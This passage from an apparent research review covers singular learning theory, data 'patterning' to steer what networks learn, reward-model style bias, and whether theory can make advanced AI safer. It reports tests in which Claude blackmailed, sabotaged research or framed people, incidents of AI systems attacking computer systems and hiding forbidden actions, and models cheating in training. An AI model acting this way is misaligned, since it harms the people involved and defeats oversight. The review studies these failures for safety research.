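Without a plateau, however, comparisons between estimates are less reliable. Suppose component $A$ has 10 directions of curvature 1, and $B$ has 100 directions of curvature 0.001. At $t=10$ the formula gives 4.5 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$, so $A$ looks more complex. At $t=10{,}000$ it gives 5 for $A$ and 45 for $B$, so $B$ looks more complex. Researchers who rely only on the order of their estimates need to show that it stays the same over a range of temperatures. The warning that training may favour a simpler rule than the intended one still follows from comparing volumes, but a calculation based on λ alone could misidentify which rule training favours.

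### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

Both sides of this dispute assume a Bayesian learner. Rubin and colleagues trained their networks with noise that makes the weights sample from a posterior, but developers train real models with variants of SGD. SGD approximates Bayesian sampling when its noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point and the loss has no degenerate directions, but neural networks meet neither condition.

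A model with one parameter shows how the noise differs. Suppose the correct answer for input $x$ is $sx$ and the model outputs $wx$. For half the squared error, the gradient on a single example is $-(s-w)x^2$. This varies between examples when $w$ is wrong, but it is zero for every example once $w=s$. SGD then stops, whereas a posterior based on finite data would still be spread around $s$. If the labels contain random errors $\xi$, the gradient has an extra term $-\xi x$, which keeps the parameter moving even at the correct value.

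*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for deep linear networks, under simplifying assumptions about how the layers line up. If the labels contain no errors, each pattern the network learns settles at the same value as under noiseless gradient descent; otherwise, the final distribution is approximately Boltzmann. In the paper's experiments, a model whose noise depends on the current parameters described SGD more accurately than Langevin dynamics, whose noise is uniform, both during learning and at the end.

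Other studies that they review also found that SGD slows down along degenerate directions and can get stuck there, which Langevin dynamics does not. SGD can also keep circulating around a solution, which no system in thermal equilibrium does. These differences matter for singular learning theory because they arise where the landscape is degenerate. However, experiments by Vyas and colleagues on transformers and image networks suggest that the noise has little effect on the result. When they switched from high to low noise partway through training, the networks reached the same solution as with low noise throughout. This eases the concern about the details of the noise, but it does not show that the solution is the one a posterior would favour.

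The gap also affects measurements made during training, before the network has settled. Cai removed the noise of random batches from the variance-based estimate for five small image networks and found that the estimate fell until midway through training, then rose. Without this correction it kept falling, so the choice of estimator can reverse an apparent trend.

The main evidence that SGD behaves like a posterior is that small transformers move from simple solutions to complex ones in the order the free energy formula predicts. But gradient descent can produce such an order without any noise. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, the learned strength $w$ of a pattern with true strength $s$ grows as

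$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2w\,(s-w).$$

If $w$ starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.0, and a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 3.5. Corlouer and colleagues found that SGD keeps this order and mainly changes how long each step takes. A progression from simple to complex is therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian account. Better evidence would come from cases where the free energy formula and noiseless gradient descent predict different solutions.

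## Can the theory be used to choose what a network learns?

Researchers can also test a theory that links training data to internal structure by using it in reverse. They calculate which data should produce a chosen structure, retrain a network on those data, and check whether the structure appears. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

### Inverting the response

A susceptibility measures how a posterior average responds to a small change in the training data. Patterning uses several such averages at once, for example one for each attention head. Let $d\mu$ be the list of changes in these averages and $dh$ the list of changes in the weights of individual training samples. For small changes, and up to a constant factor,

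$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

where the matrix $\chi$ has a row for each average and a column for each sample. To obtain a chosen $d\mu$, a researcher has to solve this equation for $dh$. Samples usually far outnumber averages, so many solutions exist. The pseudo-inverse $\chi^\dagger$ gives the one with the smallest sum of squares:

$$dh = \chi^\dagger d\mu, \qquad \chi^\dagger = \chi^{T}(\chi\chi^{T})^{-1}.$$

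The second formula holds if no row of $\chi$ is a combination of the others.

Suppose there are two averages, A and B, and three training samples. The goal is to lower A by 1 and raise B by 1, so $d\mu = (-1, 1)$.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of A | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Response of B | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Calculated change in weight | −1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |

Here

$$\chi\chi^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}6&3\\3&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad (\chi\chi^{T})^{-1}d\mu=\left(-\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13\right),$$

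so the answer is a third of row B minus a third of row A. It changes A by $-\tfrac23-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-1$ and B by $-\tfrac13+\tfrac23+\tfrac23=1$. Adding 1 to the weight of sample 2 alone would have the same effect, but its sum of squares is 1 instead of 2/3.

Raising A and B together by 1 takes a smaller change, $(\tfrac13, 0, -\tfrac13)$, because the samples tend to move both averages in the same direction. If the two rows were identical, no reweighting could change A and B by different amounts. If they were nearly identical, small errors in the measured susceptibilities could cause large errors in the calculated weights.

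### Preventing or speeding up a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the 3-million-parameter language model in which the second principal component of the susceptibilities had identified the induction circuit. When the goal is to strengthen or weaken one component, the pseudo-inverse solution is simply to reweight the tokens according to their scores on that component.

They scored the tokens in part of the original training data and retrained the model with four weightings of the loss. They multiplied the loss on tokens with strong induction scores by 0, 1, 2 or 4, left it unchanged on tokens whose scores had the opposite sign, and gave the remaining tokens weights in between. They ran each weighting with four random seeds.

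With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and matched repeated patterns more strongly. Ordinary training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of 4 often produced three. Removing the induction tokens also changed the heads' responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and all three altered weightings gave a higher loss on the original data.

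The experiment confirms that the scores identify the tokens that matter for this circuit. However, induction heads continue repeated phrases, so anyone who knew this could have found suitable tokens with a text search. Wang and Murfet do not report a comparison with such a search. In two smaller experiments they chose the changes by hand. In one, they shortened long runs of spaces, and the model no longer organised its responses to spaces by the length of the run. Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to improve in larger models, because the computation needed for training grows faster with model size than the computation needed to measure one checkpoint.

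### Choosing between two rules that fit the data

Their second experiment is closer to the alignment problem, because the training data don't determine which rule the network learns. In the task, which Li and colleagues designed in 2025, a small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 brackets and decides whether it is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting (the Nested rule) or by counting brackets (the Equal-Count rule). The omitted sequences are used as the test, where a network that follows Nested scores near 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores near 0.

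Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so by the free energy formula the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient $\lambda$. To steer training towards one rule, we should choose data that lowers that rule's coefficient relative to the other's. If the two rows of $\chi$ have equal length, as in the example above, the best weights are proportional to the difference between the rows. Wang and Murfet therefore measured the responses to 1,024 training sequences in 30 trained networks. They compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count, and looked for the sequences whose responses differed most.

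Two recognisable types emerged. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and were expected to raise the coefficient of Nested. "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other and tend to close brackets before opening them. They were expected to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each type and replaced some of the incorrect sequences in the training data with them. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so the new labels do not favour either rule.

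They then trained 100 networks on each data set. The mean test score was 0.310 on the original data. It fell to 0.004 with the almost-nested sequences, where every network learned Equal-Count, and rose to 0.497 with the almost-equal sequences. The second effect may have been weaker because almost-equal sequences were already more common. Among 100,000 random sequences, about 3,700 are almost equal and about 500 are almost nested.

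Wang and Murfet also estimated $\lambda$ for 15 of the original networks on each data set. The almost-nested sequences raised $\lambda$ for Nested, as intended, and hardly changed it for Equal-Count. The almost-equal sequences did not raise $\lambda$ for Equal-Count but lowered it for both rules, and much more for Nested. The odds depend only on the difference between the two coefficients, so the larger drop for Nested still favoured Nested, just as a rise for Equal-Count would have.

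The added data were meant to make Equal-Count more complex, but they made Nested simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change may have been too large for a linear formula, as they had removed about two-thirds of the original incorrect sequences to make room for the new ones. Test scores alone would not have revealed the error. This matters if developers hope to use patterning to control internal structure, since they could get the right behaviour for a reason they had not predicted.

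### Reducing style bias in a reward model

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, applies the method to a reward model, a much larger network with a practical fault. Reward models learn to predict human preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they tend to prefer long answers with headings and lists, even when a plainer answer is better. In open preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time, and reward models exaggerate this tendency.

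Wang and colleagues measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the same style as the incorrect answer on the Normal split, and the less elaborate style on the Hard split. A model that relies on style will do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

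They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of answers. The three averages were its losses on the three splits, and the target was $d\mu=(2,-1,-2)$, meaning a higher loss on Easy, a slightly lower one on Normal and a lower one on Hard. Each training pair $j$ then received the weight

$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j ,$$

with $\alpha=250$. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the size of the weight.

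Over five training runs, mean accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, a gain of 14.2 points with a standard error of 1.2. Accuracy on Easy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model became less biased. It did not get better at judging content, because accuracy on Normal, where style gives no clue, fell by 1.5 points.

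These averages combine very different results across subjects. Accuracy on Hard rose by 36.0 points for general chat and 13.7 for mathematics, but only 0.3 for computer code. The worst side effect was a drop in accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these questions, the correct choice is a helpful answer and the incorrect one is a refusal. Accuracy on the Easy version fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

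Each weight belongs to one training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the cause. They found 2,112 pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected answer was a refusal less than half as long. The average weight of these pairs was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole data set. More than a quarter had negative weights, and for those the swap trained the model to prefer the refusal. When Wang and colleagues set all 2,112 weights back to 1 and retrained, the fall on these questions shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. This is good evidence that the weights on these pairs caused most of the fall.

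They also tried a finer target that used separate losses for five subject areas on each split. It nearly eliminated the fall on harmless questions, but the gain on Hard was smaller, at 10.2 points. This target reduced the weight of one large group of training pairs that seemed useful, because those pairs improved Easy more than Hard.

The weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for other Gemma models without new measurements. With the first target, accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore partly reflect the training data, but they also depend on the model family or its training setup. Reusing the weights avoids repeating the original measurements, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's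 B200 processors.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

Wang and colleagues calculated the weights from losses on the full set of RM-Bench comparisons, then reported accuracy on the same comparisons. They also used the benchmark to choose the target and its strength. Three averages over thousands of comparisons contain little information about individual answers, but the weights could still fit patterns specific to the language model that rewrote the answers in different styles. Calculating the weights from half the prompts and testing on the other half would help to settle this.

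A second benchmark, RewardBench 2, has its own prompts and answers. Accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points with the first target and 4.3 points with the finer one. Wang and colleagues had consulted this benchmark too when choosing their settings, so it is not a fully independent test.

The calculated weights correlate only weakly ($r=-0.23$) with the difference in length between the two answers. To test whether length alone was enough, Wang and colleagues built weights from word counts and scaled them to match. These weights overshot so far that the model did better on Hard than on Easy. Wang and colleagues did not tune the rule's strength, and a weaker version might have done better.

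The closest alternative changes the model's internal activity without retraining it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, created 500 pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted and one plain. They used sparse autoencoders to find ten features that responded strongly and consistently to formatting, then set those features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. Across six models based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on Hard rose by an average of 7.3 points (range 3.4 to 10.3). Accuracy on Easy fell by an average of 5.1 points.

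| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning, three averages | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Patterning, fifteen averages | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |
| Length rule (one run) | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −4.9 | −9.4 |
| SteerRM, best of six models | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +1.6 | not reported |

The finer version of patterning and the best configuration of SteerRM give almost the same result, although on different reward models. SteerRM takes far less compute, and in this configuration its features came from examples outside the benchmark. When Sun and colleagues took the examples from RM-Bench itself, SteerRM's gain on one model reached 13.2 points, close to patterning's 14.2. On reward models based on Gemma 2 2B, however, patterning gained 16.0 points with borrowed weights, while SteerRM gained 5.7 with features found for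 that model.

Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers. This reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their features also transferred between models. Features from one model raised another's accuracy on Hard by 28.4 points but cut its accuracy on Easy from 91.9% to 54.2%.

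### Influence functions

Statisticians have had a tool for predicting the effect of individual training examples since the 1970s. An influence function estimates how some quantity $\phi$ would change if example $i$ had slightly more weight. At a minimum of the total training loss with curvature matrix $H$, it is

$$-\,g_\phi^{T}H^{-1}g_i ,$$

where $g_\phi$ and $g_i$ are the gradients of $\phi$ and of the example's loss. The formula fails if $H$ has no inverse, as in a singular model, so practitioners usually add a constant $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction. With one parameter, a curvature of 4, $\gamma=1$ and gradients of 2 and 3, the estimated influence is $-2\times3/5=-1.2$.

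Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace this formula with the negative of the covariance between $\phi$ and the example's loss over the local posterior. This is the same covariance that defines a susceptibility, apart from the subtraction of the average loss. They show that if the posterior is roughly Gaussian around the solution, its covariance matrix is $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the spring that holds the parameters in place. If $\phi$ and the example's loss are also roughly linear there, their covariance is $g_\phi^{T}(H+\gamma I)^{-1}g_i$, which gives the older formula with its added constant. Singular geometry can therefore matter only through what these approximations leave out.

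So far, there is little evidence that the extra terms improve predictions. Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and compared the resulting losses with the predictions. The Bayesian method was about as accurate as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. On Pythia-14M it was less accurate, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. Its clearest advantage was speed on large models when there were few queries.

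Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 method, Infusion, that uses classical influence functions in reverse, to calculate small edits to training documents that change a retrained model's behaviour in a chosen way. Nobody has yet compared classical influence functions with patterning on the same reward-model target. If patterning, which uses the posterior, did better, and mainly in directions where the curvature vanishes, that would be evidence for the singular part of the theory.

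### How much depends on singular learning theory

The equation $d\mu=\chi\,dh$ comes from linear response, which applies to both regular and singular models, and the pseudo-inverse is ordinary linear algebra. The reward-model study does not estimate the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Baker and colleagues link susceptibilities to changes in $\lambda$, but their argument is about how the training loss rises around a solution, whereas the reward-model study tracks losses on a separate benchmark. The result therefore fits Vaintrob's view that thermodynamic ideas can work without singularities.

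Singular learning theory helps justify the measurements. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Elliott and Murfet that, with enough data and suitable temperatures, the estimated susceptibilities approach the true ones even in singular models. The proof does not cover errors in the sampling, and it extends to the pseudo-inverse of the estimates only if a small constant is added to stabilise it, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

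Wang and colleagues tested even linear response only partly, because the changes were so large. At the strength they used, the loss on Easy should rise by about 2 and the loss on Hard should fall by about 2, according to the formula. For comparison, a model that gave even odds on every pair would have a loss of 0.69. They acknowledge that theory supplied only the direction of the change, and that they had to find a workable strength by trial.

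The bracket experiment gives singular learning theory more support, because it targeted $\lambda$ itself and the preferred rule shifted as the free energy formula implies. But the estimates came from one temperature, so they could reflect the volume of good parameters at that scale without a true singularity. The formula also poorly fits the proportions of networks that learned each rule. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ implies odds of 200,000 to 1. For about 31% of the networks trained on the original data to learn Nested, the two coefficients would have to differ by only about 0.07, unless terms the formula omits cancelled a larger difference. A simpler explanation is that random starting points and the path of training decide which rule many networks learn.

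## Would a better theory make advanced AI safer, and could it come in time?

Patterning reduced a real fault in a reward model, so theory can already guide some changes to training. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that theory will make advanced AI safer. It may address the wrong failures, developers may be able to manage without it, it may speed up dangerous capabilities before it improves safety, or it may arrive too late.

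### Reinforcement learning, rare situations and goals

Most results so far describe the average behaviour of networks that learn from a fixed source of examples. Alignment researchers worry more about agents that learn by acting, pursue goals nobody intended, and misbehave only in situations that training did not cover. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls contexts in which an AI system could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". A system has to behave well on these inputs, but developers cannot safely test it on them because a failed test could itself be disastrous.

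In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), Elliott, Murfet and colleagues extend Watanabe's theory to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret. They prove that a learning coefficient governs how the posterior concentrates on particular policies. The theory predicts that an agent will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and an agent in a small grid world did so. This is an early result. Plain gradient descent can also produce a progression from simple to complex, and a grid world is much simpler than the environment of an agent that writes software. Kosoy and Appel's regret bounds also apply to agents that act, but they do not protect against irreversible mistakes.

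Hoogland proposes extending susceptibilities to cover unfamiliar situations. Susceptibilities capture only the first-order effect of a small change in the data. Higher-order terms could cover larger shifts, and Hoogland hopes the second order will be enough, as it often is in physics.

The earlier example with four sampled parameter settings shows how this can fail. The first-order formula worked when 1% of the data came from the new source. At 30%, the formula would predict an average of 0.25 for $f$, which is impossible because $f$ is at least 1 in every sample. The exact average is 1.14. Adding the second-order term would not help because it is zero here. The expansion also describes a network retrained on the new mixture, whereas a deployed network usually keeps its parameters while its inputs change.

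Other programmes have similar gaps. ARC's theorem about estimating rare failures covers only random networks, and the belief states studied by Simplex do not reveal goals. The objection therefore fairly describes the results to date, but it also applies to testing, since a test suite contains only situations that developers thought of and could safely set up. Any assurance about dangerous inputs will require an account of how behaviour in tests carries over to those inputs.

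### What developers achieve without the theory

Developers have made considerable progress by experiment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional tests in which Anthropic's model Claude could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The researchers then trained the model further on different kinds of data.

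| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data gave the same improvement as a data set 28 times larger, even though it resembled the tests much less. In the advice data the user faces the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, whereas in the tests Claude has to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit. These results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The misbehaviour rate rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

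In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

AI agents can now do some of this research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods, test them and improve them against public benchmarks. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Neither study needed a mathematical theory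 of learning.

These methods work best on failures that someone has already found and measured. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind can make misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. They do not fully understand why some of their better methods work, which limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. They also do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

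Seven months later, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also listed recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers may find such behaviour harder to notice as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

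Singular learning theory and its rivals set out to explain poor generalisation, so Lindsey's assessment strengthens the case for having some theory. But Lindsey's team responded by shifting from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks towards work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey's team still studies the basic science of generalisation, alongside monitoring and the investigation of incidents.

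Theorists could answer the criticism that their work is unnecessary by predicting results like those of Kutasov and colleagues. A useful theory would let them predict, before anyone trains a model, which of several data sets will improve behaviour far from the training examples. Patterning can already estimate how individual examples affect a chosen measurement, but nobody has shown that it can rank data sets by how well they instil good conduct in an agent.

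### The steam-engine analogy

Hoogland argues from history that trial and error will not be enough. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steamboat at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought-iron boilers instead of cast-iron ones, safety valves and pressure tests. According to Hoogland, it also asked for research into what would happen as pressures and temperatures rose, and thermodynamics later provided a deeper understanding. For AI, guardrails and evaluations of dangerous capabilities are the counterparts of the valves and pressure tests, and theorists now have to provide the deeper understanding.

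The physicist Ard Louis made a similar comparison at an Oxford seminar in November 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *Morning of Theoretical Physics*, Louis said that people built steam engines long before they had thermodynamics, and that thermodynamics then let them build more efficient and safer engines.

The chronology only partly supports the analogy. Denis Papin invented the safety valve around 1680. Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave its laws their modern form around 1850. The committee's practical advice therefore came before the theory. Much of the later safety work was also practical. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used US government money to study experimentally why boilers exploded. In 1852 Congress required inspections and pressure tests for passenger steamboats, and American engineers published a standard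 boiler code in 1915.

Boiler design also relied on a different branch of science. The wall of a cylindrical boiler of radius $r$ and thickness $t$, holding steam at pressure $p$, has to withstand a stress of about

$$\sigma = \frac{pr}{t}.$$

Doubling the pressure doubles the stress unless the wall is twice as thick. The formula comes from balancing forces and does not involve heat. Engineers also needed to know how strong their iron was and whether it had corroded, which they could learn only by measuring and inspecting it.

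Thermodynamics affected efficiency more directly. Carnot's work implies that an engine can turn at most a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of its heat into work, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the absolute temperatures of the boiler and condenser. With a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 19% for a boiler at 100°C and 36% for one at 200°C. Steam at 200°C has about 15 times atmospheric pressure, so the theory gave engineers a reason to build more dangerous boilers.

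The history of steam engines is good evidence for studying failures scientifically and enforcing standards, but weaker evidence that safety has to wait for a fundamental theory. One difference between boilers and AI does support Hoogland's case. Engineers learned from many boiler explosions, but if the first serious failure of a very powerful AI system were also the last, people would have to rely on understanding they already had. The history of steam engines has no example of anyone succeeding under that condition.

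### Whether capabilities would benefit first

Carnot's formula also illustrates the worry about side effects. Nate Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that most research that helps people aim an AI system also helps them make it more powerful. He expects that researchers who look closely at a network's internals will find a tangle of hacks and inefficiencies. Anyone who can untangle it can make the network more capable, probably before anyone can give it the right goals, so alignment would always lag behind capabilities.

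A 2024 white paper from the American Mathematical Society presents the same effect as a benefit, saying that deeper mathematical understanding will let AI developers make the most effective choice first instead of eventually finding it by chance.

Researchers at Timaeus accept much of this. They say developers already use essentially the same methods for alignment and capabilities, with different data. They also concede that progress in their theory would not guarantee safety by itself and would put a greater burden on other kinds of safety work. Their reason for accepting the risk is that such progress may be necessary if current methods are not on course to give AI systems the right goals, but this does not reduce the risk.

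So far, these tools have done little to make models more capable. Wang and Murfet's reweighted data made their language model worse at predicting ordinary text, and ARC's estimation method was no more efficient than ordinary training. These results will be less reassuring if the theory improves. If patterning ever lets developers choose what a network learns, they will be able to choose skills as easily as values. Research on bounds and certificates, such as compact proofs, carries less risk of advancing capabilities, because proving that a network is accurate does not improve it.

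A commenter on Soares's post doubted that safety and capability can be separated at all. The commenter disputed the claim that the Wright brothers succeeded because they worked on steering while their rivals simply added engines and crashed. In the commenter's account, the brothers spent years improving their gliders and correcting faulty aerodynamic data, then solved steering quickly once a glider flew well enough. The example partly supports both sides, because the Wrights needed a capable glider to learn how to control one, but they could steer it in 1902, a year before they fitted an engine.

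Soares thinks the prospects for aligning systems smarter than people are quite dim without a science of artificial minds, and would prefer to stop building more powerful systems altogether. As a fallback, AI could become a science again, provided that something kept the new knowledge from leading to catastrophe first. Researchers would show their understanding by writing small programs by hand that do what networks have learned to do, and by predicting strange failures before anyone observes them. Regulators could then base licences on theories that had passed these tests, which would be easier than judging between rival hunches.

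Even a well-tested theory may break down under new conditions. Soares gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which succeeded in many experiments but fails near the speed of light. For a satellite in low orbit, the Newtonian formula for momentum is wrong by about three parts in ten billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the true momentum is 2.3 times what the formula gives. An AI system that could seize power would similarly be in a situation that no laboratory had reproduced. A theory has an advantage over test results because its assumptions are explicit and people can examine them, but somebody still has to notice which of them will fail.

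### Money and time

The theory has developed slowly. After more than two decades, researchers still disagree about whether Watanabe's work applies to large networks. Meanwhile, AI models have improved faster than ARIA planned for.

Public funding for this research is small compared with the AI industry's spending. ARIA's £59 million is the main British commitment, and much of the remaining money now goes to cybersecurity. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for learning theory, complexity theory and guarantees for reinforcement learning, along with more empirical topics. Resolution's $160 million, which comes from a private philanthropic funder, is more than both combined.

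AI systems that prove theorems could matter more than the money. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time if an external force acts on the fluid. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) describes the announcement and the dispute over credit. The proof checker Lean can verify some of the year's other AI proofs line by line.

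Several open questions about neural networks have exact statements, so an AI system could attempt them now. Two examples are Lau and colleagues' conjecture about the spring in their estimator and the convergence of SGLD on deep linear networks. If AI sped up mathematics, researchers would also find mistakes sooner, such as the wrong learning coefficient in Vaintrob's post about a network that learns zero.

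Other questions lack a good definition. Theorists want to know whether SGD behaves enough like the posterior, but they have not agreed on how close is close enough, or in which respects. Greenspan and colleagues can state the bound they want in one line, but someone still has to find the coarse features that make it true. Poorly chosen definitions can lead to a theorem that is correct but irrelevant. Theorems about networks with a fixed kernel, for example, leave out feature learning. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not whether a real language model satisfies them.

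How much time AI provers save depends on how researchers find definitions. If a result takes 18 months, split equally between finding a definition, proving a theorem and testing it on networks, instant proofs would cut the work to 12 months. But if researchers have to try ten definitions, and each needs six months of mathematics before its flaw appears, instant proofs would save five years. The second case seems closer to how this field has worked, since critics have often refuted a proposal with a simple counterexample, as Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick did with the coin.

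Mathematicians disagree about whether proofs without understanding are worth having. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields. They argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding, and that producing true statements ever faster could harm mathematics. Proofs and Prompts published two replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and called understanding in some sense a luxury. In the other, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan questioned the assumption that AI will excel at proofs but stay poor at understanding.

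How much an unreadable proof helps AI safety depends on how people use the theorem. If it certifies that a chip or code meets a specification, Nguyen's view is reasonable, because engineers need to understand what the theorem states and Lean can check the proof. An unreadable proof would help much less if developers want to know why a training method fails in unfamiliar settings. In both cases people have to understand the definitions and assumptions, because a correct proof about the wrong property would give them false confidence.

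Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and then announced a move to OpenAI, argues for applying mathematics to this problem. In *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) writes that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of a technology "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Tsimerman wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions. Formal language can help with definitions as well as proofs. Skalse and Murfet, for instance, narrowed their disagreement considerably once they saw they were discussing two different puzzles about generalisation.

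AI agents may also help to find definitions, especially where they can measure success. ARC, for example, can compare any proposed estimate of a network's average output with sampling that uses the same amount of computation. An agent could test thousands of ideas this way, as the agents of Chen, Wen and Kirchner did with safety benchmarks. No comparable score exists for whether a formal definition of harm, honesty or a goal captures what people mean. Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately left such tasks out, citing an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgement lets their errors pass unnoticed. If an AI system proposed the definition people would use to judge whether it was safe, they would need to be able to evaluate that definition themselves.
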